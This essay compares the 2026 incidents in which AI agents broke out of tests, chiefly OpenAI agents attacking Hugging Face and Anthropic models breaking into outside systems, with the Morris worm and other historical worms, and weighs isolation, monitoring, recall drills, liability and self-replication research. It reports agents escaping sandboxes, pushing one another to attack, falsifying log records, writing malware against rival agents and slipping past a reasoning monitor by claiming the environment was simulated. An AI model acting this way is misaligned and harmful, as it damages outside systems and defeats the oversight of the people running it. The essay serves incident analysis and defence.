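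Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, made the remark that others repeated on a 5 August panel at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had to go back to the worm for anything that would change thinking about infrastructure as much. Joyce was comparing the effect on people's thinking, though the headline sounds like a ranking by damage. Such a ranking would be hard to defend, because the WannaCry worm disabled hospital computers in 2017, whereas OpenAI's agents mainly took credentials and private code from one company.

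The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) relies most heavily on the comparison. The American think tank published the essay on 17 August. Its author, who is writing a history of hacking, expects agents to escape tests again. He or she wants governments and companies to build up their ability to respond, as they did with CERT after 1988, instead of banning kinds of experiment. The author says Morris intended to measure the network, but his program could not have done so. The author also says OpenAI's role first emerged in a conference talk, but OpenAI had announced it on 21 July. Neither error affects the argument, which depends on what the accidents had in common.

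### Good intentions

Morris did not mean to slow anyone's computer, and Welchia's unknown author meant to repair computers. Both programs still caused harm because, as a side effect of spreading, they overloaded machines and networks.

Programmers' good intentions made a difference when they left out the code needed to do a particular kind of harm. At Xerox, Shoch and Hupp left out the code that operates a disk, so their runaway worm crashed a hundred Altos but erased no files. Morris's worm contained no commands to damage data, which is the main reason it was cheap to clean up after. But these precautions protected machines only against the kinds of harm the programmers had thought of.

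AI agents' scruples also gave little protection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of agents taking on one another's goals.

Anthropic first blamed its models' break-ins mainly on the test set-up, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. In a later assessment, it withdrew this explanation and admitted that it had relied too much on the models' own statements. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stood down only when the evidence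 was unambiguous. The most reassuring case had seemed to be the research model that stopped on its own, but that was probably luck, because the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

### Untested boundaries

OpenAI and Anthropic both designed these tests on the assumption that agents could not reach the internet, though a team at OpenAI had seen some agents do so in late May. In Anthropic's tests, one request from inside a test machine would have revealed the open connection, but apparently nobody sent one. OpenAI's network controls would have blocked such a request. On 9 July they blocked a connection from an agent that had taken full control of its virtual machine, but the agent then got out through the package store. To find that route in advance, somebody would have had to attack the barrier.

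A clean result from ordinary tests is weak evidence that a boundary holds. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If that rate applied to every run independently, a trial of 100 runs would have had a 99.6 percent chance of showing no break-ins, and testers would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. These figures are only a rough guide because the runs were not really independent: four of the six attacked the same company.

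That search had also missed some runs. While assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic found more runs with internet access. One of them included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that had gone unnoticed since January 2026. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Rep. Casar's office, which knew only of incidents since April when it wrote to Anthropic, had already complained that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them.

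Experimental code can stay contained by luck, so a boundary that has never failed may never have been tested. The MIT team ran a live copy of the Morris worm behind a bridge that did not fully isolate it, and reported no infection. The Toronto team did much better by checking its barriers every minute, but it still found a flaw in its rules after the experiments were over.

### Numbers that nobody had worked out

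Morris chose to let one copy in seven skip the infection check without calculating how many copies would reach a busy host. Samy Kamkar made a similar mistake when he expected his MySpace worm to spread slowly. The comparable number at OpenAI was each agent's reasoning budget. The company set some budgets far above what its products allow, to measure the most its models could achieve, and learned only afterwards that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board.

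Limiting how far each copy of a program can spread does not keep the total small if every new copy can spread too. Stuxnet's makers limited each infected USB drive to three machines. If each of those machines infected one new drive, and each new drive infected three more machines, more than 88,000 machines would be infected after ten rounds. This calculation is only illustrative, because Stuxnet could also spread in other ways.

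The runaway worm at Xerox is the counter-example. Shoch and Hupp thought the cause was a copy corrupted on its way between machines, not a badly chosen number. A simulation would have revealed the danger only if they had thought to include corrupted copies.

Testing an AI agent in a simulation raises a further difficulty, because the agent may notice that the setting is simulated. Anthropic built a replica of the Mythos 5 incident in which the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time, but only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to real systems.

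### Stopping what has started

Morris had no way to recall his worm. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, he briefly considered releasing a second worm to stop the first. He was probably right not to. Reaper had worked against Creeper because both could run only at a few sites, whose operators had agreed to take part. Welchia, released onto strangers' machines to remove another worm, caused problems of its own.

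OpenAI had an advantage over Morris because its models ran on its own computers. Responders could have ended the test on 27 June, when they traced an alert to it, but the staff on call advised against stopping it. The company did not act until 20 July, and then took nine days to find the last known version of the research model.

Stopping agents also does not remove what they leave behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key and credential-forging tools that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Copies of ANIMAL on archive tapes and of Duff's virus on backup disks posed the same danger. According to OpenAI, responders in July had to rebuild the affected systems as well as end the runs.

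The Xerox worm shows that a recall prepared in advance can work, although the recall could not restart the crashed machines. Similarly, PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

### The links that carried the fault and the cure

In 1988 the groups that stayed connected worked out how to stop the worm fastest, and sites that switched off their mail missed the instructions. Network connections also helped the defenders in 2026. While ending the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside machine the agents had used as a base. Its staff matched these logs with the company's own records to reconstruct the attack, and used openly available AI models to decode most of the agents' encrypted commands.

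Disconnecting was still the right response inside OpenAI. On 20 July it initially blocked all outgoing connections from the affected research environment, and it later removed the package store. This slowed researchers but did not cut off anyone helping to solve the problem. In 1988, disconnecting could do so because the network that carried the worm also carried the warnings and repairs. The better precaution is to keep a separate way for responders to reach one another, such as the telephone numbers that Berkeley and MIT used.

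Joyce said companies should install manufacturers' updates on internet-facing devices immediately, without testing them, because attackers using AI may exploit a newly announced flaw before the tests are finished. He accepted that a faulty update could cause an outage, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024.

The older cases support him only in part. Bostic's first repair for sendmail opened a new way into its debugging mode, but posting it quickly was still worthwhile because he corrected it about five hours later. Duff's experiment is a stronger warning, because the automatic system that spread his virus at Bell Labs did not check what it was sending. Installing updates without testing them would be reasonable only if the recipient could at least be sure who made them and that nobody had altered them since.

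### One flaw in many places

The Morris worm spread widely because so many hosts ran software descended from the same Berkeley code. In July 2026, the same weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing software let agents run commands on 41 of its servers. The common element can also be a supplier, as in Anthropic's four incidents, which all took place in tests built by one contractor. That contractor's networks had reportedly also been online in tests for OpenAI and Meta.

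Variety among hosts protected some sites in 1988, such as Ohio State University, but it did not stop the Toronto worm, which looked for a weakness in each host. A specialist quoted in Fortune (2026) makes the same point about the Toronto experiment and calls it a wake-up call like the Morris worm. So variety will probably protect less against agents than it did against Morris's program, though agents will still need to do more work to attack each host.

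Common software also makes repair easier. When the worm spread, one fix from Berkeley could protect thousands of machines. If every host had run different software, the network would have needed many fixes, and most of its managers would have had no one to write them.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the theory behind the Foundation's title in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Closed valves blocked the emergency feedwater, a relief valve stuck open, and a control panel light led operators to think that it had shut. They misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Each fault was manageable alone, but nobody had planned for them to happen together.

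Perrow argued that two properties make such combinations dangerous. One is interactive complexity, where parts of a system affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see, often because the parts share a component. The other is tight coupling, where each step follows quickly from the last and leaves people little room to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mistake in one department can usually wait to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow thought that accidents there were "normal", by which he meant that they followed from the design, not that they happened often.

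In his view, better management could not fully prevent them. Tightly coupled systems need strict central procedures, while complex ones need people on the spot who are free to improvise, and one organisation can hardly provide both. Adding safety devices may not help either, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

OpenAI's package store illustrates that last argument. The company had installed it partly so that test machines would not have to contact public software sources directly, but the agents used it to reach both each other and the internet. The Morris worm also fits the theory, because its overload was self-reinforcing.

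But "normal accident" may excuse too much in these cases. Perrow did not apply the term to every failure in a complicated system, and he later declined to count the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers went ahead despite warnings. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that led its staff to the right test. Morris could have found the problem with exempt copies by arithmetic. Perrow's theory explains why small faults combined, but in both cases someone had a fair chance to prevent the outcome.

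### Respond, restrict or give up

The Foundation's author acknowledges that Perrow wanted society to consider redesigning or abandoning some technologies, but claims he overlooked that accidents might cost less than redesign. This is unfair to Perrow. In the last part of his book, he weighs each technology's potential for catastrophe against the cost of its alternatives. On that basis he proposed abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricting marine transport and some genetic research, and keeping and improving other technologies, including chemical plants and air travel.

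The author has better arguments for concentrating on response. People can study the causes of an accident at home and find weaknesses before an enemy exploits them, while an enemy will not publish its methods. Response teams also help against deliberate attacks, which a ban on experiments would not stop. The network of teams that began with CERT took until about 2005 to build, and the author does not think there are two decades to spare this time. Cohen's complaint about his university also supports this view, since a ban mainly stops people who would have asked for permission.

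Perrow argued for giving up some technologies because a society cannot learn from an accident too destructive to recover from. People could learn from the Morris worm with little harm done because it contained nothing destructive. If it had erased files, a good response afterwards would not have restored them. The July attack also did fairly little harm, but OpenAI did not warn Hugging Face until nine days after it began, and by then the agents had finished.

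A response centre also depends on somebody noticing a break-in, and the two victims that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed theirs. Only the tester could have caught those break-ins early, by checking the connection or watching the runs. The Foundation for American Innovation is right that banning security tests would be a mistake, because developers would then release models without knowing what they can do. Requiring testers to isolate and monitor their experiments would allow the tests to continue. This is closer to Perrow's middle course of restricting a technology, and the evidence from 2026 supports it better than relying on response or giving up the tests.

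### Research ethics for people outside the experiment

Network researchers already had guidance on such restrictions. The US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report in 2012. It adapted the principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement on research with human subjects, to research on computers and networks. The Menlo Report's four principles are respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and the public interest. Beneficence means weighing likely harms against benefits, reducing the harms, and planning for any that still occur.

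Respect for persons normally involves consent. Cohen had permission from the people who ran his university's computer, while Morris asked nobody. Consent is harder for AI testers to get, because the people at risk are those the test is not supposed to reach. Nobody could have asked Hugging Face to consent to an accident. Testers then have to rely more on the principle of beneficence, by limiting what can get out and planning how to warn people if something does.

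AISI's test is harder to defend on these terms than a misconfigured one. AISI knowingly gave agents internet access and did not instruct them to leave outsiders alone, so a volunteer maintaining a software project had to deal with an agent's invented identities. Measuring what an attacker could do has real value, but the test burdened an outsider who had not agreed to it.

### Isolation and outgoing traffic

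Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, such tests must run in a sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and testers must keep the access keys for that service out of the agent's reach. They should verify this setup before each evaluation. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

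Evidence for isolation comes from one case where it held and one where it was incomplete. The Toronto worm took control of most of its test network but could not change the filter outside its virtual machines. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection but got out through a service that did. OpenAI now says that high-risk work may not have even an indirect path to the live internet, and it applies separate network limits to the sandbox and to the larger group of computers around it. According to OpenAI, many of its tests remained paused while it moved them to the new environments, so the isolation also delayed testing.

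Some critics think that a network connection was unnecessary. In The Stack, a technology news outlet, a specialist named Keirstead suggests that an agent should request software from outside operators, who would put it where the agent can read but not change it. He also says that high-security tests normally use a hardware data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. Such a setup would be slower than a package store, but it would have removed the route that OpenAI's agents used.

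Written instructions help, but they are a weaker limit than these. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Anthropic now tells testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that its normal product instructions can cut attempts a hundredfold. Even with that reduction, about seven of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would still have done so, and one is enough if it shares what it finds. Duncan Greatwood, the head of a security company, told Nextgov/FCW that agencies should put "hard bounds" around agents because agents can bypass instructions (*Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, 2026).

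### Trials before the real run

Anthropic asks its partners to attack their own sandbox before using it. The model looks for weaknesses in the configuration, then tries to get out, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. Staff should supervise closely, and the test should run without an internet connection, preferably inside a second sandbox. Such a test might have exposed OpenAI's package store. It would be less informative if the model did not try its hardest, and no one has yet published how many flaws these tests miss.

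Testers must also confirm that each exercise has a solution. The impossible exercises at OpenAI and the faulty instructions at AISI suggest that this helps, since agents with no permitted way to succeed often looked for one that wasn't permitted. It does not remove the danger, because some of AISI's agents went beyond the test even when they had everything they needed.

During a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its training environments for similar defects, such as broken tasks or ways to cheat. To test the effect of such defects, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly. The experiment is good evidence that flawed training environments can make a model misbehave, but it does not show how much they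 contributed to the summer's incidents.

### Live monitoring

Monitoring has to happen during the run to stop anything. Anthropic tested several monitors on its first three incidents after the fact.

| Monitor | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitor that blocks actions during tests | caught this behaviour reliably |
| Filters sold with the Claude Fable 5 model | would have blocked all three |
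| Filters for agents that work with little supervision | would have blocked two |
| Later review that reads the model's reasoning | missed Mythos 5, caught the others |

The most useful warning is the last result, in which Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. A monitor that looks at network connections doesn't have this weakness, because the connection is real whatever the model writes about it. The results are also limited because Anthropic tested on attacks it already knew about. OpenAI ran a similar test of a monitor that can pause a long session and alert the user. In a replay of a small set of earlier cases, it caught considerably more misconduct than before, and what it missed was minor.

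Monitoring can still fail if people ignore its alerts. Human reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false alarms, much as OpenAI's staff let their test continue in June. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff paged for a severe alert are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

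### A recall that somebody has tried

By that timetable, OpenAI should have paused the September run within about an hour. California says in its complaint that the run continued for two hours. The company was still extending its monitoring, so the new rule may not yet have covered that run, but the delay shows why a procedure needs to be rehearsed. OpenAI is also building tools it lacked in July, which would let responders halt every test of a given kind or every copy of a given agent at once.

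A rehearsal can be simple. Testers can start harmless copies on all the machines involved, disconnect a few, send the stop command and count the copies still running. They should then reconnect the missing machines and count again. With agents, they should also check for leftover passwords, accounts and files, since these survived in both the Toronto run and the July attack. No published case describes such a drill before an experiment, so the only support for it comes from cases where people had to improvise a recall or use an untested one.

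## Where does the comparison with AI agents fail?

The comparison is weakest on how the programs spread. Morris's worm copied itself onto every machine it entered and ran there. The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI agents of 2026 stayed on computers that their developers or testers controlled and attacked other machines remotely. The worm was also a fixed program with one author, so managers could block it, programmers could read it and a court could hold Morris responsible. An agent differs on each of those points, sometimes to the defenders' advantage.

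### Who wrote the break-in

Morris wrote every step of the worm's attacks and then chose to release it. OpenAI's staff gave their agents hacking exercises, but the agents themselves picked Hugging Face as a target and worked out the steps of the attack. OpenAI had also tried to contain its agents, so it seems less to blame than Morris.

Morris wrote an infection check, not the overload, which came from what many copies of the worm did together. OpenAI similarly set the conditions that led to the attack by training the research model to be highly persistent, giving some agents very large reasoning budgets and setting them exercises that had no solution. In both cases people chose the starting conditions without working out what they would lead to.

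This difference matters more for prevention than for blame. Leaving code out of an ordinary program limits what it can do, and the Xerox worms could not access disks because they had no code for it. An agent is not limited in the same way, because it can write the missing code itself. Guan and colleagues found that the Toronto worm exploited known flaws about as often without standard attack software as with it.

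An agent may even write a worm. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, describes a test on a single virtual machine. The testers told each agent to convert a system from Python into a different programming language, and no agent knew about the others. Within four hours, the agents had noticed conflicting activity and written self-replicating malware to attack one another. They also disabled user accounts and stopped programs that other models were using. The agents were competing for one machine, so the test is weak evidence that an agent would release a worm onto a network. Even if one did, the worm would be an ordinary program that could run without the model, and closing the holes it used would stop it, as in 1988.

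### Patching against something that can change its method

Morris's worm had four ways into a machine and could not find new ones, so a manager who closed all four was permanently protected from it. Stanislav Kazanov of the software company Innowise, quoted in Mousicos's *AI Worms* (2026), says that defenders traditionally neutralised a worm "by plugging that specific hole".

Repairing the flaw was not enough to contain OpenAI's agents, which got out through a different one within days. The Toronto worm also exploited flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. Guan and colleagues added three hosts with vulnerabilities made public in April and May 2026. Using published information about them, the worm gained administrator control in 41 of 67 attempts. On two of those hosts, the only extra information it needed was a single document with public instructions for the attack.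 The worm was following instructions there rather than discovering flaws, but that is enough to be dangerous in the days between a flaw's announcement and its repair.

An AI worm's copies can also learn from one another, while the Morris worm's copies shared nothing and repeated one another's work. According to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, in a test that Anthropic published in October 2026, the success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones, when copies inherited notes from earlier attempts.

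Patching is still worthwhile, because an agent cannot use a flaw that the owner has fixed and needs time to find another. Some defences work whatever the method of attack. Renaming the compiler in 1988 stopped the worm however it had got in, and the filter around the Toronto network worked without anyone knowing which weakness the worm would use. Such defences are more valuable than repairs to single flaws when attackers can adapt.

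### Switching the agents off

Unlike the copies of Morris's worm, the agents of 2026 ran where their developers or testers could switch them off. Of all the differences, this one favours the developers most. It will last as long as the most capable models are too large to run on the machines they break into and their developers don't release them for others to run.

However, an off switch helps only once somebody has noticed a reason to use it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both connected their models with the break-ins only after the break-ins had ended. Stopping the model also does not stop software that it has already placed elsewhere, such as the package that Mythos 5 published. In that respect the model was like Morris rather than the worm, because taking Morris away from his terminal on the evening of 2 November would not have slowed the worm.

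Finally, whoever runs the model controls the off switch. The Toronto worm used a model that anyone could download. Guan and colleagues designed it so that copies on weak machines would send requests to copies on machines with suitable processors, and would switch to another such machine if one failed. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes an intermediate design from Anthropic's October report, in which an agent steals credentials and uses them to buy access to a commercial model. The company selling the model could cut off the agent, but would first have to work out which customers' accounts it was using.

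### Noticing the intrusion

People noticed the Morris worm because it overloaded machines, but agents usually put no such strain on the systems they enter. An alarm for breakout attempts also would not have detected Anthropic's models leaving their test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) points out that they did not need a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) to reach the internet, because the connection was already open.

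OpenAI's agents once overloaded the package store, and the company found that intrusion the next day. A quieter escape a few days later went unnoticed. This fits the pattern of 1988, when people noticed the Morris worm because it overloaded the computers it infected.

An AI worm that carries its own model may be harder to hide than a break-in by a single agent, because it has to send a very large file to every new host. According to TechRadar, Anthropic expects such a worm to have to choose between speed and stealth, because defenders could look for model files of several gigabytes arriving on newly infected devices and for unusual traffic between machines. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a specialist named Watkins says that copying a full language model is not like copying a small worm, and that something as powerful as Anthropic's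 Mythos could not currently replicate itself.

The size of the model matters a great deal here. A one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours to transfer over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), stored at one byte each, takes 12 minutes. A company that monitors its network should notice the larger transfer but might miss the smaller one, which is no larger than many ordinary downloads. Most people don't monitor their home networks.

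### Reading the code and reading the logs

Within about a day and a half of the worm's release, a team at MIT could tell from its source code that it contained no instructions to do damage later. Testers cannot rule out a behaviour in an AI model this way, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters, not on a list of instructions that a disassembler could recover. Researchers can study some of what happens inside a model, but they cannot determine from this what it will do in a new situation.

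Analysts of the Morris worm mostly lacked logs, but AI developers can keep every command an agent gave and much of its written reasoning. Investigators can often use these records to see what an agent was trying to do. Anthropic found its own break-ins this way and urged other laboratories to review their transcripts too.

An agent that controls a machine may be able to change the records on it. Guan and colleagues did not accept the Toronto worm's logs as proof that it had spread, because the worm could rewrite its own code. They also checked each host directly for a working copy of the worm and administrator's access, and reported only the results on which the logs and the checks agreed. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in the records that METR examined. Anthropic says that its models never tried to conceal what they had done, and that a single copy of the model acted alone in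 each incident. If so, Anthropic's records are easier to trust than OpenAI's, but this is the company's judgement of its own models.

Logs also record only what an agent did, so they cannot replace the assurance that the source code gave in 1988. Testers have logs only while the model runs on their own equipment, so if an AI worm ran its model on captured machines, its developer would have no transcripts to search.

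### Who answers for an agent's acts

Morris's case was simple in one respect, because a single person had deliberately sent his program into other people's computers. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the same law. The likely reason is that the law still applies only when somebody intentionally enters a computer or intends the damage. OpenAI's staff may have been careless, but nobody there decided to enter Hugging Face's systems.

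Prosecutors might try to treat the agents' intentions as the company's. In 1909, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*, the US Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates that its staff had arranged. Courts have since attributed employees' intentions to a company when the employees acted within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. But an AI agent is not an employee, and the law does not recognise it as a person who can intend anything. If a court treated the agent as a tool, prosecutors would need to show that a person meant to use it for the break-in. The law under which Morris was convicted therefore probably does not cover an accidental escape, though no court has decided the question.

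Civil law fits these cases better, because a court can judge how the company behaved without deciding what the agent intended. A victim claiming negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI would find it hard to call the July attack unforeseeable after two months of warnings. California's claims of public nuisance and unfair competition also do not depend on whether anyone at OpenAI meant to enter a particular computer.

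A stricter rule would make developers pay for any damage by an escaped agent, however careful they had been. American courts already apply such a rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The argument for it is strong when the developer holds all the records and victims cannot inspect the test, because victims then have little chance of proving carelessness. The argument against it is that developers test models with filters switched off to learn what the models can do before selling them. If the rule made those tests expensive, some developers might run fewer of them, even though their models would be just as capable.

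Responsibility is also harder to assign when several organisations share a test. Anthropic and its contractor misunderstood each other, and the agents Trajectory Labs ran reportedly used Google's model. Of the 2026 cases, the break-in at WorkOS looks most like Morris's, because one researcher was running his own tool.

"The agent chose to do it" is a poor defence for the people who ran the test. The Cornell commission blamed Morris for an overload that it did not think he had chosen to cause, and a company can be held to the same standard without anyone deciding whether its agents have intentions.

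### How well AI models can copy themselves

Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?* quotes Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency, as saying that "several breakout events" in 2026 have settled whether AI worms are plausible. Those events show that agents can break into real organisations, but the agents worked from elsewhere. A worm also has to copy itself to the new host, start running there and repeat the process. The evidence about these steps comes from laboratory tests.

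The AI Security Institute tested the steps of self-replication separately in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), which set models 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, getting a model's weights (the file that holds its parameters) out of a protected system, copying a model onto new computers, and keeping it running there. No model could do everything. The institute reported that the models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites that rent it out, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. It did not claim that a model which passed every task could replicate itself in practice, because the whole sequence might be harder than its parts. The tests date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

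In March 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of 32 AI systems had copied themselves in its tests. The team usually told the systems to do so. In one further trial, an older system copied itself to another device without an explicit instruction, which is more worrying but is only one case.

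In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether models could hack into computers and install a copy of a model there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes how Qwen3.6-27B, a downloadable model, spread across four virtual machines on three continents, exploiting a different vulnerability each time. Euronews (2026) reports higher success rates for commercial systems, with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeding in 81 percent of tests and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Those two installed a Qwen model rather than copies of themselves, so their results measure skill at breaking in and setting up software, and only the Qwen runs were self-replication.

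The Fudan evaluation of June 2026 tested only whether AI models could break into a server. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, built 300 target servers around 30 vulnerabilities published from 2015 to 2025. Each server had one vulnerable service and either one or three services with no known flaws, so the model had to find the right one. Each of the 19 models started with only the server's network address and could use ordinary scanning software and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks. An attempt counted as a success if the model could run commands on the server before it reached a limit, such as 40 minutes or 40 steps.

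Success rates across the 19 models ranged from 10.7 percent to 69.3 percent, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 at the top. The extra services made little difference, as the average rate was about 39 percent with one safe service and 36 percent with three. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to break into more servers, with a correlation of 0.89 on the simpler targets and 0.83 on the others.

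Luo and colleagues gave each model three tries at each server and counted the server as broken into if any try worked. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a model could score 69.3 percent by succeeding in about a third of its tries (1 − 0.675³ ≈ 0.693). This way of counting suits a worm, whose copies can keep trying, but it overstates how reliable a single attack is. All the models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score higher.

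### Anthropic's tests of October 2026

In a report of 12 October, Anthropic examined whether a model could spread through cheap household devices without a data centre. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three experiments. In the first, researchers ran a model of about 26 billion parameters across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. In the second, Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware.

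The third experiment tested whether an agent could spread between devices. Researchers put an agent on one of eight simulated Android devices in a closed network, each with an open maintenance connection that required no password. The agent had to find another device, transfer the files and start a model there. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. But GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte and would not fit on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device.

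The only model that could spread did not fit on the devices. Some press accounts missed this. Formosa Deportiva, for example, reported that Anthropic's program spread autonomously through smart televisions, which conflates the first experiment with the third. Nothing spread among the 15 boxes, which the researchers had networked themselves.

The TV boxes' speed was also a serious limit. At 0.39 tokens per second, the 15 boxes together would produce about 34,000 tokens a day. If an attack took 300 requests of 1,000 tokens each, they would need about nine days for one host. Those request figures are a guess for illustration, though the Toronto worm did need hundreds of requests.

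The finding about small models may still hold, even though the Toronto worm copied itself to most of a network using a model that fit on one graphics processor. That processor had 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than a TV box. Guan and colleagues had also written special tools for packing up the worm and starting a copy, because the model kept making errors when it did this unaided. With those tools, the worm put a working copy on 88 percent of the hosts it had fully captured. A person who wanted to build an AI worm could write similar tools, so the Toronto worm is the better guide to deliberate misuse. Anthropic's result is more relevant to a model that tries to spread with little preparation by anyone.

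Anthropic expects the gap to close soon. According to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, models under 30 billion parameters could already do the separate steps but struggled with the whole sequence. If they kept improving at their historical rate, they could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026. That forecast is for a version of the task from which Anthropic had removed some security steps, and the company said it had not yet seen a complete rogue replicator.

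### Test networks and defended networks

All the recent tests made breaking in easier than it would be on a well-maintained network, and most left out part of what a worm has to do.

| Test | What made breaking in easier | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research, May 2026 | deliberately vulnerable machines | commercial models did not copy themselves |
| Luo and colleagues, June 2026 | a known flaw on every server, ready-made attacks, a statement that the attack was authorised | copying, and moving on to other machines |
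| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | a planted weakness on every host, no intrusion detection, every host able to contact every other | running the model on captured machines, which they tested separately |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | no password on any device | running the controlling model on the devices |

A defended network differs from the test networks. Its managers have fixed most published flaws, so an attacker may find none on a given host. They divide the network into sections so that one captured machine cannot contact all the others. They watch for intruders, sometimes with decoy machines that legitimate users have no reason to use. Luo and colleagues warn that decoys and active defences would affect their success rates, and that a large attack would require a model to gain further privileges and move through the network, which they did not test. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*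 quotes a specialist who made a similar point about Palisade's servers, where the researchers had placed the vulnerabilities for the models to find.

Security managers disagree about how much the disorder of real company networks protects them. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet says that real networks are "messy", with old systems and inconsistent settings, which makes it harder for a worm to spread than in a laboratory. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security thinks the same disorder helps a worm spread, because known flaws and weak passwords survive on forgotten machines and in exceptions to the rules. Both can be right about the same network, since a worm might often fail on unfamiliar machines and still find enough neglected ones to keep going, as the Toronto worm did.

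The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence from a real company, and its result was more serious than any in the table. But the agents started from exposed login credentials, and hundreds of them ran on OpenAI's computers. A worm running a small model on captured machines would have far less computing power.

Large parts of the internet are more like the test networks than like a defended company's network. Scripps News reports that Kimwolf, a network of hijacked machines, infected more than 2 million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. Schneier told Scripps News that owners cannot repair many such devices, and that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy another. Anthropic expects an AI worm on devices like these to take days to double. If it doubled every three days (again a guess for illustration), it would need about nine weeks to grow from one device to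 2 million. Defenders would have more time than in 1988, but most owners would not know their devices were infected.

The skill needed to find new flaws may be what limits worm attacks on well-maintained computers. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive worms of 2017. Both used attacks that the National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked only weeks earlier. GovAI concludes that developing attacks of that quality is the main technical obstacle to a data-destroying worm, and that many people would be willing to launch one if they could. It notes that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005.

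The Toronto results suggest that a worm can spread without such attacks where easier weaknesses are common. Even WannaCry depended on people neglecting to update their computers. Guan and colleagues note that a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months. The obstacle GovAI describes matters most for computers whose owners install patches. It may already be shrinking, since Axios reports that OpenAI's models exploited a zero-day to reach the internet.
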